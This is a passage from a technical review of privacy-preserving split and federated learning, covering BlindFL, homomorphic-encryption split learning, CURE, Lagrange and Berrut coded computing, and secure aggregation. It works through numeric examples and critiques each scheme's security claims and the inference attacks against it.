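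Suppose A has a feature of 3 and its weight is 5, made up of A's share, 12, and B's share, −7. B has given A an encrypted copy of the −7. The encryption, a scheme called Paillier, lets A add encrypted numbers and multiply them by numbers it knows, but only B can decrypt the results. They compute 3 × 5 as follows:

1. A multiplies the feature by its own share and gets 36.
2. A multiplies the encrypted −7 by 3 to get an encrypted −21. It subtracts a random number, say 10, and sends the result to B, which decrypts −31.
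3. A adds the 10 to its 36 and gets 46. The parties now have shares of 46 and −31, which add up to 15.

They do the same for B's features with the roles reversed. A then sends its total to B, which works out the first layer's combined output. B can't subtract its own contribution to find A's, as a hospital could in the earlier example, because B doesn't know its own weights.

B runs the remaining layers in plaintext and sends A the encrypted gradient. The parties use it to update their shares of A's weights, and neither sees the gradient for those weights.

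Fu, Xue and colleagues tested whether A needs to be kept from seeing its own weights. In ordinary split learning, A could predict the labels in one dataset from its own activations with an AUC of about 0.9, 0.06 below the joint model. With only its share of the weights, its AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. They then tried a simpler version, in which the parties share the weights at the start but A sees the gradients and applies them to its own share. A's predictions became accurate again, and making B's fixed share larger hardly helped, because everything the model learns goes into A's share and B's fixed share hides very little of it. A large mask therefore doesn't protect the labels by itself, contrary to the size argument for SplitHappens.

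BlindFL has a standard proof of security against one honest-but-curious party. The proof treats the first layer's combined output as something B is allowed to see, but B could use this output and its gradient to learn about A's features. Fu, Xue and colleagues prove only that infinitely many values of those features would fit what B sees. This guarantee is weak because those values could all lie in a narrow range. For example, if two people's ages add up to 180, infinitely many pairs of ages are possible, but both people must be very old.

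Accuracy was about the same as for ordinary training on the combined data. The amount of computation depends strongly on how many entries in the data are zero. In an advertising dataset with 10 million columns, the average row has only 12 non-zero entries. BlindFL took 0.034 seconds per batch for the matrix multiplications. SecureML, an earlier system that secret-shares the features as well as the weights, ran out of memory. A variant of SecureML in which a third party prepares the multiplication triples took 47 seconds. Secret-sharing the features hides which ones are zero, so SecureML has to process all 10 million columns.

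On a dataset with 28 columns and no zeros to skip, the SecureML variant took 0.002 seconds and BlindFL took 0.066. BlindFL therefore suits the sparse tables common in advertising, if both companies accept that B sees the combined output. It isn't designed for images or text, which are rarely split between companies.

### One server and an encryption key

With homomorphic encryption, a client needs only one server, so it doesn't have to trust two servers not to collude. *A More Secure Split* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023) applies it to a network that classifies heartbeats. The client encrypts its activations with CKKS, a scheme for approximate calculations on fractions. The server multiplies the encrypted activations by the weights of its single layer and returns the resulting scores, still encrypted. The client decrypts the scores, turns them into probabilities and computes the loss.

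In the backward pass, the client sends the server two unencrypted gradients, one for the layer's outputs and one for its weights. *Split Without a Leak* (Nguyen, Khan and Michalas, 2023) showed that the server can use them to solve for the encrypted activations, because the weight gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the activations. The attack is much like dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient in federated learning. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on an earlier protocol that sends the same messages, and recovered activations that looked very similar to the client's.

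Their test used batches of five heartbeats and five classes, so that the output gradients form a square matrix that the server can try to invert. But the gradients for one example's class scores always add up to 0, like the 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7 in the earlier example, so the matrix has no exact inverse. With batches of four, as in *A More Secure Split*, the server can normally recover the activations exactly.

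*A More Secure Split* includes a security proof, but the proof concerns an outsider who intercepts or alters messages and isn't working with the server. It could be correct even if the server reads the client's activations.

To fix the leak, Nguyen and colleagues have the client send only the output gradient. The server calculates the weight gradient from the encrypted activations, so its updated weights are encrypted too. Errors would build up if the server kept calculating with encrypted weights. To prevent this, it adds noise that only it knows and sends the weights to the client. The client decrypts them and sends them back, and the server removes the noise.

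The server therefore gets its new weights unencrypted after every batch. It knows the old weights and the step size, so it can work out the weight gradient from the change in weights and solve for the activations as before. Errors from the encrypted arithmetic might make the result less accurate, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. The labels are even easier to recover. The client has no layers with weights after the server's, so the output gradient has its only negative entry at the correct class. Both protocols use U-shaped split learning to keep the labels private, but they send the server a message that reveals them.

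The encrypted protocols also send far more data and take far longer to train. The most accurate encrypted version of the smaller network in *A More Secure Split* reached 85.41%, compared with 88.06% without encryption, but sent about 4.5 terabytes per pass over the data instead of 33 megabytes. The protocol in *Split Without a Leak* reached 83.49%, with 240 gigabytes and 2.25 hours per pass. Unencrypted split training took less than nine seconds. *Split Without a Leak* reports cutting traffic by a factor of almost 160, but that is relative to the setting of the earlier protocol that sent the most data. Relative to the earlier protocol's most accurate setting, the reduction is about 19-fold.

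### Encrypting the server's weights

Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues (2024) point out in *CURE* that earlier combinations of split learning and homomorphic encryption had no formal security definition or proof. Their system keeps the server's weights encrypted under the client's key throughout training. It reverses the usual order of split learning: the server runs the first layers and the client runs the last. The server sends its encrypted output to the client, which decrypts it, finishes the forward pass and returns an encrypted gradient that the server uses to update its weights.

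CURE is meant for a client that owns the data but wants to store them elsewhere. The client can encrypt both the training examples and the labels, or only the labels. Kanpak and colleagues suggest encrypting only the labels for genetic data labeled with autism diagnoses, reasoning that the genetic data generally don't reveal the diagnosis. But genetic data can identify people, so many clients would probably want to encrypt both.

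Kanpak and colleagues give a kind of security proof that SplitHappens lacks. In the proof, they replace every encrypted message the server sees with an encryption of random numbers. An honest-but-curious server that could tell the difference could also break the encryption scheme, so the proof covers any method of analysing the messages, not just known attacks. PCAT would also fail, because the server never has a model it can read.

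Kanpak and colleagues added the errors of encrypted arithmetic to ordinary training, because fully encrypted training would have taken too long. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four small networks. On a large heartbeat dataset, one pass of their protocol on six processor cores took 5.28 hours with a single encrypted layer and 18.93 hours with every layer encrypted. An earlier protocol by Khan and colleagues took 20.15 hours with a single encrypted layer.

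The client doesn't always save work this way. In a test with LeNet, a small image network, the client needed 23 seconds to train the whole network without encryption. When the server handled the first two layers, the client needed 37 seconds, because encrypting and decrypting took longer than the training it avoided. When the server handled nine layers, the client needed 2.3 seconds, but the server's time per image on 40 cores rose from 0.2 seconds with one layer to 3.2 seconds with nine.

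CURE suits a hospital that rents storage and computing power and wants the finished model for itself. It is less suitable for a company that wants to sell access to its half of a model, because the company can't use that half without the hospital's key. If the hospital decrypted the weights for it, the company could run PCAT.

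## Can coded computing hide clients' data and models?

Two servers that multiply secrets with Beaver's triples have to exchange messages for every multiplication. In coded computing, each machine runs a whole calculation on its own share and returns one result, without contacting the others. Researchers developed the technique to deal with slow machines. A job divided among 100 computers normally takes as long as the slowest one, but if the pieces overlap in the right way, the first 90 results may be enough. Mixing random values into the pieces also hides the data.

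### Lagrange coding

*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) combined the two ideas by extending Shamir's scheme. Suppose the owner of some data, called the master, wants three workers to square the number 5 without learning it. All arithmetic is again modulo 97. The master puts the secret 5 at point 1 and a random value, say 20, at point 2. The line through them is u(z) = 15z − 10. The workers receive its values at points 3, 4 and 5, which are 35, 50 and 65, and return the squares, which are 61, 75 and 54.

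The three results lie on the curve u(z)², which has degree 2, so three points are enough to determine it. Its value at point 1 is the square of the secret. The master computes this value as 6 × 61 − 8 × 75 + 3 × 54 = −72, which is 25 modulo 97. The multipliers 6, −8 and 3 depend only on the choice of points.

As with Shamir's shares, one worker alone learns nothing about the secret, but two workers who pool their shares can recover it, for example by computing 3 × 35 − 2 × 50 = 5.

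With a single secret, this is Shamir's scheme with the secret at point 1 instead of 0. It improves on Shamir's scheme by putting several secrets on the same curve. Suppose the master puts 5 at point 1, 9 at point 2 and the random value 20 at point 3. Workers at points 4 to 8 then hold 38, 63, 95, 37 and 83. They return the squares 86, 89, 4, 11 and 2, from which the master can decode 25 and 81, the squares of the two secrets. Each worker stores and squares only one number. Under Shamir's scheme, each worker would store and square two numbers, but three workers would be enough.

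In general, a curve through K secrets and T random values has degree K + T − 1. If the workers apply a polynomial of degree D, their results lie on a curve of degree (K + T − 1) × D, and the master needs

(K + T − 1) × D + 1

results to decode it. This number is the recovery threshold. It is 3 in the first example and 5 in the second. Each worker beyond the threshold allows for one slow worker, while correcting a false result takes two extra workers. Yu and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, no scheme can manage with fewer if its shares are sums of multiples of the data and random values. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Lagrange Coded Computing*, later gave each worker several coded pieces, which lets the master trade computation against communication.

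Any T workers who collude learn nothing about the secrets, but a slightly larger group may learn something about them without being able to recover them. In the second example, the workers at points 4 and 5 can compute 2 × 38 − 63 = 13, which cancels the random value and tells them that twice the second secret minus the first is 13.

The recovery threshold makes it hard to run a whole neural network this way. A ReLU isn't a polynomial, so one would have to replace it with something like squaring, and each squaring doubles the degree. Ten squarings in a row give a degree of 1,024, which requires 1,025 workers even with one secret and no protection against collusion.

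Yu and colleagues trained a linear regression on 40 Amazon machines and found Lagrange coding up to 13.4 times as fast as dividing the work without coding. But they included no random values in those tests and used ordinary instead of modular arithmetic. The speed-up therefore comes from not waiting for slow machines, and the tests don't measure how much adding privacy would slow the training.

Lagrange coding also assumes that the master owns the data and that the workers know the function they compute. If that function is a trained model, every worker has a copy of it. Split learning needs a different arrangement, because the clients own the data and want to hide both the data and their models from the server that decodes the results.

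### FedVS: sharing both data and weights

Li, Yao and Liu (2023), in *FedVS*, adapted Lagrange coding to vertical federated learning with a server that holds the labels and the later layers. They wanted to stop attacks such as UnSplit, in which a server recovers a client's data and model from its activations, and also to avoid waiting for slow clients. FedVS assumes that everyone follows the protocol, but that the server is curious and that up to T clients may pool what they see. It works as follows:

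1. Before training, each client converts its data to whole numbers modulo a large prime and divides the rows into K blocks. It puts these blocks and T random ones on a curve, and sends every other client one point on it. Each share is 1/K of the size of the client's data.
2. At the start of each round, every client shares its current weights in a similar way, using new random values.
3. Each client now has a share of everyone's data and everyone's weights. It multiplies each data share by the matching weight share, adds up the products for all clients, and sends the total to the server.
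4. These totals lie on a curve of degree 2(K + T − 1). From any 2(K + T − 1) + 1 of them, the server decodes the sum of all the clients' activations, including those of clients that haven't replied yet.
5. The server divides the sum by the number of clients and runs its own layers on the result. It then updates those layers and sends every client the gradient for the averaged activations. Each client uses this gradient and its own uncoded data to update its weights.

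The server therefore never receives the activations of a single client. It can decode only because the clients' models are very simple. For a client with features x, the activations are

h = x·W₁ + x²·W₂ + … ,

where the powers apply to each feature separately. A bank that knows customers' ages and incomes could use a weighted sum of age, income, age squared and income squared. The client computes these powers before it shares its data, so the only multiplication on shares is data times weights. This keeps D at 2 however many powers the model uses.

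No term in these polynomials can multiply two features, such as age and income. The server's layers can still learn such combinations, but only from the weighted sums that reach them. In the main test on Fashion-MNIST, the clients used only the first power, so each client's model was a single matrix multiplication. Li and colleagues also compared types of client model on Fashion-MNIST, with four clients and a 13-layer network on the server. Accuracy was 88.19% to 88.49% with the polynomial models and 90.48% to 91.53% with convolutional ones. They call this performance comparable, but a loss of two to three percentage points is substantial on such an easy dataset.

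### What the FedVS theorems cover

The first theorem shows that, with N clients, the FedVS server can decode the exact sum even if up to N − 2(K + T − 1) − 1 of them are late. With 28 clients, K = 6 and T = 1, the server needs 13 results, so 15 clients can be late. With six clients and K = 1, three can be late if T is 1, but only one if T is 2, and T cannot be 3.

The theorem assumes that every client has already distributed its weights for the round. If a client is too slow to do this, the others cannot compute with its weights, so the sum has to leave that client out.

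The second theorem concerns collusion. The shares that any T clients hold have zero mutual information with the other clients' data and weights, so those clients learn nothing about either by pooling their shares. This follows directly from the properties of Lagrange coding. The theorem covers only the shares, however. Clients also receive the gradient in step 5, which they could use to infer labels, as in ordinary vertical federated learning.

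Li and colleagues' third theorem, which concerns the server, shows that a client's upload has zero mutual information with that client's data and model. They conclude that FedVS "completely mitigates" leakage from data inference and model stealing attacks on a client's output. The proof is correct but covers only individual uploads, and the server always combines at least 2(K + T − 1) + 1 of them to get a sum that depends on the clients' data.

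A stronger theorem would show that all the uploads together reveal only these sums. Protocols that decode a product of shares usually add further random values that cancel out at the points holding the answer, so that the rest of the curve is meaningless. FedVS has no such step. The omission may be harmless, but the third theorem doesn't rule out a leak or address what the sums themselves reveal.

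The claim about model stealing is too broad for another reason. PCAT requires a readable server model but not the client's activations. In FedVS, the server can read its own weights and the labels. If the server also had enough labelled examples with all the clients' features, it could try to train replacements for all the clients' models at once.

### The FedVS experiments

Li and colleagues tested FedVS on six datasets, with 6 to 28 clients and T = 1. They slowed half of the clients with random delays that averaged two to four seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for the rest. They compared FedVS with waiting for every client, ignoring the slow ones, letting clients update at different times, and waiting for every client while adding noise to the activations for privacy.

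FedVS was more accurate than all the alternatives throughout training on two image datasets and two datasets in which each client has a different description of the same object. The other two were tables of credit-card customers and of voice measurements from people with and without Parkinson's disease. On these, ignoring slow clients or letting clients update at different times gave quicker results at first, but FedVS eventually became more accurate. Noise reduced accuracy on all six datasets.

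These results depend heavily on the delays, which Li and colleagues chose themselves. All the clients ran on one machine with a simulated network. When the delays were longer than the calculations, a small K gave the fastest training because the server needed fewer results. When the calculations took longer, a large K was better because each client had less to compute. Raising T slowed training because the server had to wait for more clients.

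FedVS also gives each client more work. In ordinary vertical learning, a client processes only its own features, but in FedVS it processes every client's features on 1/K as many rows. If N clients have equally many features, this multiplies each client's work by N/K, which is nearly five for N = 28 and K = 6. Each client must also send a share of its weights to every other client in every round. Li and colleagues didn't compare this added computation and communication with that of homomorphic encryption or two-server protocols, and they didn't run any attacks on FedVS.

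*Secure Vertical Federated Learning Under Unreliable Connectivity* (2023), which appeared a month after FedVS, also addresses both unreliable connections and leakage from the messages in vertical learning. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) divides the server's role among several servers that compute jointly on protected values. It also adds noise to the model they release, because the joint computation doesn't protect its result.

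### Why shares made of real numbers leak

FedVS and the original Lagrange coding both work with whole numbers modulo a prime. This gives perfect secrecy, but results that are too large wrap round. In the example modulo 97, a secret of 10 would decode to 3 instead of 100. Neural networks multiply and add thousands of fractions, so the prime must be very large or the rounding very coarse.

*Analog Lagrange Coded Computing* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and Avestimehr, 2020) avoids wrap-around by using ordinary real and complex numbers, and the recovery threshold stays the same. For a function of degree 2, the paper's formulas imply that each extra bit of precision halves the upper bound on the error. With modular arithmetic, it takes six or seven extra bits to halve the smallest error achievable without wrap-around.

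However, real-valued shares always leak a little. Modulo 97, the master can choose a mask for which all 97 values are equally likely. But the real numbers go on forever and the probabilities must add up to 1, so any real-valued mask is more likely to fall in some places than in others.

Analog Lagrange coding draws its masks from a normal distribution. Suppose the mask has a standard deviation of 100 and the secret is either 0 or 10. If a worker receives a share of 250, the mask was either 250 or 240. A mask of 240 is 28% more likely, so the share is weak evidence that the secret is 10. With a standard deviation of 1,000, 240 is only 0.25% more likely, so larger masks reduce the leak but never remove it.

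Soleymani and colleagues limit the leak with a result from radio engineering. They treat the data as a transmission, the masks as noise and the colluding workers as a set of receiving antennas. For one worker whose share is a times the secret plus b times the mask, the worker learns at most

log₂(1 + a²s² / b²σ²)

bits, where s is the largest possible size of the secret and σ is the standard deviation of the mask. If a and b are equal and σ is ten times s, the limit is about 0.014 bits.

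That limit applies to a single number. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 44 bits. For comparison, 33 bits are enough to identify one person among eight billion. The true leak may be far below the limit, but the limit alone doesn't guarantee much privacy for an image.

Sharing the same number repeatedly is also risky. A worker that receives 100 shares of it with different masks can average them, which reduces the noise by a factor of ten. This matters in training, because clients share weights every round and the weights may change only slightly between rounds. Averaging modular shares doesn't help the worker, because each new mask hides the secret perfectly.

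Larger masks make the results less accurate, especially after multiplication. In one comparison of error limits, Soleymani and colleagues set σ to 10¹² for data no larger than 100. Squaring a mask of that size gives about 10²⁴. Neighboring 64-bit floating-point numbers of that size are more than 100 million apart, so the square of the data would be lost unless the computation used higher precision.

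Recent work tries to get more privacy from a given amount of noise. *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (Borah, Harshan and Sharma, 2026) shows that the leak depends on which points the colluding workers hold. If the master distrusts particular workers, it can give them the points that reveal least, although this makes corrupted results harder to locate.

Sharma, Borah and Harshan (2026), in *Basis Selection For Analog Coded Computing Under Differential Privacy Constraints*, change the curve itself. In Analog Lagrange coding, the curve passes through each mask at its own point, just as it passes through the data. But nobody needs to recover the masks, so they only have to contribute nothing at the points that hold the data. This leaves many more curves to choose from, and Sharma and colleagues search these for one that combines good privacy with small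 shares.

They measure privacy by differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one part of the data hardly changes the probability of anything an observer might see. In October 2026, they tested their method by multiplying 2,000 × 100 matrices with 15 workers, three of whom might collude. At equal privacy, it was more accurate than Analog Lagrange coding over the whole range they tried. However, their guarantee covers a change to one number in the dataset, so it would be weaker for a whole patient record that fills a row of 100 numbers.

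### Berrut coding and GPBACC

Analog Lagrange coding still works only for polynomials. Berrut coding can approximate other functions too, including networks with ReLUs. It has no recovery threshold, so the master can decode from however many results arrive, and the estimate generally improves as more come in.

The original version had no masks, so the workers could learn about the data from their shares. Martínez-Luaña, Fernández-Veiga and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-aware Berrut Approximated Coded Computing applied to general distributed learning*, describe a private version called GPBACC, which also allows several data owners. An owner with K pieces of data X and T random masks R forms the function

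u(z) = q₀(z)·X₀ + … + q₍K−1₎(z)·X₍K−1₎ + q₍K₎(z)·R₀ + … + q₍K+T−1₎(z)·R₍T−1₎,

where the weights are

qᵢ(z) = [(−1)ⁱ / (z − αᵢ)] ÷ [the sum of (−1)ʲ / (z − αⱼ) over all K + T points].

Each αᵢ is the point for one piece of data or one mask. As z approaches αᵢ, the weight qᵢ approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so u passes through every piece of data. Each mask comes from a normal distribution with variance σ²/T. A worker receives the value of u at its own point, applies the function f the owner wants to compute, and returns the result. The master decodes the results with weights of the same form, using the workers' points.

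Suppose the secret is 5, at point 0, and there is one mask of 20, at point 3. The formula becomes u(z) = 5 + 5z, so workers at points 1 and −1 receive 10 and 0. If the workers return these numbers unchanged, the decoder averages them and gets exactly 5. If the workers square them first, the decoder averages 100 and 0 and gets 50 instead of 25. With more workers at the points GPBACC prescribes, the estimates of the square are 12.5 for four workers, 20.8 for eight and 27.5 for ten. A larger mask makes the error much worse. With a mask of 2,000, the estimate from ten workers would be off by more than 44,000.

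To limit the leak, Martínez-Luaña and colleagues use the same radio result as Soleymani and colleagues. Let A be the matrix of weights that the data have in the colluding workers' shares, with one row for each worker, and let B be the matrix of weights that the masks have. The most these workers can learn, for the worst possible choice of colluders, is

log₂ det(I + (s²T/σ²) · (BBᵀ)⁻¹ · AAᵀ)

bits, where det is the determinant and I the identity matrix. (The GPBACC papers print A and B where this formula has AAᵀ and BBᵀ, but the version from Analog Lagrange coding is the one that works.) They divide the result by K to get the leak per piece of data.

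In the example, the share of the worker at point 1 is 2/3 of the secret plus 1/3 of the mask. The share of the worker at −1 is 4/3 of the secret minus 1/3 of the mask. If s is 10 and σ is 100, the limits are 0.06 bits for the first worker and 0.21 bits for the second.

A bad choice of points can also expose the secret. With K = 1 and an odd number of workers, the published formulas put both the secret and the middle worker at 0, so that worker would receive the secret unmasked. The encoding formula divides by zero at this point, so the problem would probably show up when the software runs, but anyone who implements GPBACC has to move one of the points.

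Berrut coding can't provide perfect privacy here because its decoding gives approximate answers. An approximate answer is useful with real numbers, but with shares modulo a prime such as 97, a small error in a share can become a large error in the result. The method therefore needs real numbers, and real-valued masks always leak. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues attribute the impossibility to Berrut coding's use of rational functions (ratios of polynomials), but this isn't quite the reason. Once the points are fixed, the weights are constants, and constants could multiply uniformly random masks modulo a prime.

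GPBACC has two main uses, and they hide different things. In federated learning, each client sends shares of its trained model's weights to the other clients. The clients combine the shares, for instance by averaging them, and the server decodes only the combined model. In the decentralised version, one owner sends shares of its data to workers, which run a model on them. This hides the data from the workers, but they need to know the model to run it.

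| Scheme | Functions it can compute | Results needed | What T colluding share-holders learn from their shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange coding | Polynomials of degree D | (K + T − 1) × D + 1 | Nothing |
| FedVS | Data times weights, summed over clients | 2(K + T − 1) + 1 | Nothing |
| Analog Lagrange coding | Polynomials of degree D | (K + T − 1) × D + 1 | A limited amount |
| GPBACC | Many functions, approximately | No fixed number | A limited amount |

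### The July 2026 tests of GPBACC

Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing*, tested GPBACC against actual attacks. When the clients averaged their models, the encoding hardly affected accuracy, which after ten rounds on MNIST was 98.53% with GPBACC and 98.55% without it. Averaging is the easiest case because it only adds and scales the shares. When the clients instead used Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to the others, accuracy was 94.97% with GPBACC and 97.67% without it. Krum compares distances between updates, so errors from approximate decoding can change which update it selects.

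In the decentralised version, the workers ran a complete convolutional network on the coded data. After five rounds, GPBACC's accuracy was 97.16%, compared with 98.08% without protection and 97.72% with Analog Lagrange coding. GPBACC had reached 98.01% one round earlier, so these differences probably mean little. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues had to replace the network's activation functions with polynomials to use Analog Lagrange coding, which GPBACC doesn't require.

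The main privacy test was membership inference in federated learning. These are the AUC scores after 30 rounds:

| Dataset | Unprotected | GPBACC | Homomorphic encryption | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5230 | 0.5077 | 0.5028 | 0.5024 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6202 | 0.5018 | 0.5022 | 0.5012 |

On CIFAR-10, the score falls from 0.6202 without protection to 0.5018 with GPBACC, which is practically guessing, but the two scores come from attacks on different kinds of model. In the unprotected test, a malicious server kept sending one client its own updates without averaging them with anyone else's. That client's model therefore overfitted to its data, which makes membership much easier to infer. With GPBACC, Martínez-Luaña and colleagues attacked the global model, which combines the updates of all the clients.

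Averaging several clients' models would probably lower the score even without coding. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues don't report running the same attack on an unprotected global model that the server had averaged normally, which would separate the two effects. If that model also scored about 0.50, their test would provide no evidence that the masks protect membership.

They explain the difference by arguing that the server can't isolate a victim under GPBACC because it never receives a single client's update. That would be an advantage, but any method that shows the server only a combined update would have it, with or without GPBACC's masks. Their threat model also excludes an attacker who controls the server. The attackers it includes are curious clients who pool their shares, and the membership test didn't involve them.

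For the decentralised version, Martínez-Luaña and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the original and encoded data by comparing the distances between neighbouring data points. They got 1.012 bits, against a theoretical upper limit of 1 bit. The true value can't exceed a correct upper limit, so either the estimate is slightly too high, which is quite possible with this kind of method, or one of the assumptions behind the limit is wrong. They take the closeness of the two numbers as support for their assumptions, but they give no margin of error, so the estimate can't confirm the limit.

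A limit of 1 bit also allows a large leak. In the derivation of the formula, a piece of data is a single number, such as the brightness of one pixel. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are almost completely black or white, and one bit is enough to distinguish the two, so a leak of 1 bit per pixel could reveal most of the picture. Colluding workers may still be unable to rebuild the digits, because the limit doesn't provide a method for doing so. Testing whether they can would require a reconstruction attack on their pooled shares, but Martínez-Luaña and colleagues report no reconstruction or model-extraction attacks.

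## What does the revealed result still leak?

GPBACC's server decodes only a combined model, not any individual client's update. Secure aggregation does the same for a plain sum, with simpler arithmetic. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of cryptography combined with added noise, reports that Google uses secure aggregation to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it to learn which scenes its users often photograph. If every party follows the protocol and the cryptography is perfect, the server learns only the sum of the updates, but that sum can still reveal a lot about the individual updates.

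### Masks that cancel out

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number that nobody else knows. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 23, 40 and 11, with all arithmetic again modulo 97. A and B agree on 58, A and C on 30, and B and C on 71. They send the server these numbers:

- A sends 23 + 58 + 30 = 111, which is 14.
- B sends 40 − 58 + 71 = 53.
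- C sends 11 − 30 − 71 = −90, which is 7.

The server adds 14, 53 and 7 and gets 74, which is 23 + 40 + 11. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the total. A real update has thousands of entries, and each needs its own masks. In *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (Byrd and Polychroniadou, 2020), each pair of clients shares a source of randomness that gives both the same series of masks. Practical protocols also use secret sharing so that if a client drops out, the others can remove its leftover masks.

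The masks protect single updates well. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested a membership attack on CIFAR-10. With unmasked updates, up to 70% of the images that the attack identified as training images were in the training set. Masking lowered this to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

But masks can't protect C from someone who knows the other two updates, because 74 − 23 − 40 = 11. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (2025) proves that clients who pool what they know learn only the sum of the other clients' inputs. That sum hides the individual inputs only if at least two clients are outside the group.

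### How much of one client is left in a sum?

A server that knows none of the updates exactly still learns something about each of them. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, derived a limit on this leak. If the updates follow a bell curve, the sum from one round contains

(d/2) · log₂(N / (N − 1))

bits of information about one client's update. N is the number of clients, and d is the number of independent directions in which the updates vary, which is at most the number of parameters. Per direction, this is half a bit with two clients, 0.037 bits with 20 and 0.0007 bits with 1,000, so the leak falls roughly in proportion to the number of clients. For other distributions, the limit has a second term that shrinks as clients or batches get larger in number or size. The proof assumes that all clients draw their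 data from the same source, and Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind another assumption excludes networks with ReLUs.

They therefore also estimated the leak in experiments with small networks. With more than 20 clients and batches of 32 images, one round's sum contained less than 2% of the information in a client's batch on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10. The images they rebuilt from the sum by gradient matching also got worse as clients joined. But the leak grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Five per cent of a batch of 32 is also 1.6 images' worth of information, so that figure doesn't rule out the server recovering a whole image. The estimates are lower bounds, so the true leak may be larger.

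*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) gave the server a much easier task. The server has two candidate updates and must decide from one round's sum which one a client sent. It treats the other clients' updates as noise. It simulates 25,000 client updates to estimate their average and how their entries vary together, then calculates which candidate makes the observed sum more likely.

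The experiments used census records, with a model of 210 parameters, and handwritten digits, with a model of 7,850. With 60 to 90 clients in the round, the server could guess which of two candidates a client had sent while keeping both kinds of mistake (choosing the second when the client had sent the first, and the reverse) at about 0.5%. Going from 60 clients to 90 made little difference.

The attack works because the server can combine evidence from every parameter. One client among 90 barely changes any single entry of the sum, but thousands of small changes in the expected directions are unlikely to occur by chance. Under the assumptions Ngo and colleagues use to explain their results, the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart differ by at least 2√(d/n) standard deviations of the noise, for d parameters and n other clients. With 7,850 parameters and 89 other clients, this lower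 bound is about 19. Reducing it to one would take more than 31,000 clients, and most neural networks have far more parameters, so they would need even more clients.

This doesn't contradict Elkordy and colleagues. For 7,850 parameters and 90 clients, their formula gives a leak of up to 63 bits, about 0.35% of their estimate of the information in 32 MNIST digits. But whether a record was in the training data is a yes-or-no question, which takes a single bit to answer, so a small average leak is no evidence that membership is safe.

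However, Ngo and colleagues' title overstates what they tested. Their server distinguishes between two complete updates, which it has in advance and which were chosen because they are easy to tell apart. In membership inference as usually defined, the two updates would come from datasets that differ by one record. Each client in the census test had about 300 records, so those updates would differ much less than the ones tested. The experiment shows that other clients' updates do little to hide a whole update, but not that a server can tell whether one patient is in a hospital's data.

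The sum does not hide a client's entry at all where the other clients send zeros. Elkordy and colleagues give an example with four clients in which three have non-zero entries in the same places, so anything the fourth adds elsewhere is visible. They consider this unlikely in practice, but it seems quite likely for McMahan and colleagues' model with a list of typed words as input, since only one phone in a round might contain a particular rare word. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents a protocol that reveals an entry of the sum only if at least t clients contributed to it. However, to count the contributors, the protocol shows the server which entries each client changed, and in the typing example those entries correspond to the words typed.

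### Telling clients apart across rounds

The server in federated learning usually selects different clients each round, which lets it compare sums. Suppose each client contributes roughly the same number every time it takes part:

- In round 1, A + B = 13.
- In round 2, A + C = 6.
- In round 3, B + C = 9.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2A = 10, so A is 5, B is 8 and C is 1. If all three clients had taken part every time, the server would have received 14 three times and could not have worked out their individual values.

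Real contributions change between rounds. If the sums were 13.2, 5.9 and 9.1, the same steps would give 5.0, 8.2 and 0.9. With more rounds than clients, the equations are usually slightly inconsistent, and the server can use least squares, which finds the client values that minimize the total squared difference between the predicted and observed sums.

An earlier attack used this method to estimate each client's average update, entry by entry. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, found that it is usually better to separate a single score. Their server wants to know which clients have a particular record. It works as follows:

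1. In every round, the server uses auxiliary data to compute updates with and without the record, and trains a simple detector to distinguish them. The detector's score is a weighted sum of the update's entries.
2. The server applies the detector to the sum of the clients' updates. Because the score is itself a weighted sum, the result is the total of the individual clients' scores.
3. It separates these totals into an average score for each client, giving more weight to rounds in which the detector works well.
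4. It looks for the set of record-holders that best explains the totals, given how scores with and without the record were distributed in each round.

The server only needs to follow the protocol and remember who took part, so clients can't detect the attack. Kerkouche and colleagues tested it with 50 clients, five of whom had the record, and ten clients took part in each round. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients who have the record and the share of clients with the record who are flagged. Flagging every client would score 18%. The attack's best scores included 79% and 86% in two of the membership tests. The same method can also catch clients who sabotage training by reversing their updates.

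These conditions favored the attacker. In the CIFAR-10 tests, clients had as few as 25 images each, and the attack became less accurate when they had more. The attack also needs about twice as many rounds as there are clients. In a test of sabotage detection, the F1 score of ordinary least squares fell from 83% with 50 clients to 24% with 200, although the full method declined less. A phone that joins two rounds out of thousands is therefore probably a poor target. A hospital that trains with 20 others for months is a much better target if the participants keep changing.

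Elkordy and colleagues suggest reducing the leak by selecting only some clients each round, so that each client takes part less often. Their formula for this case counts only the rounds a client joins. In the example above, A takes no part in round 3, yet the server needs that round to find A's value. The formula would be right only if clients' updates were unrelated from one round to the next, but updates computed from the same local data are related.

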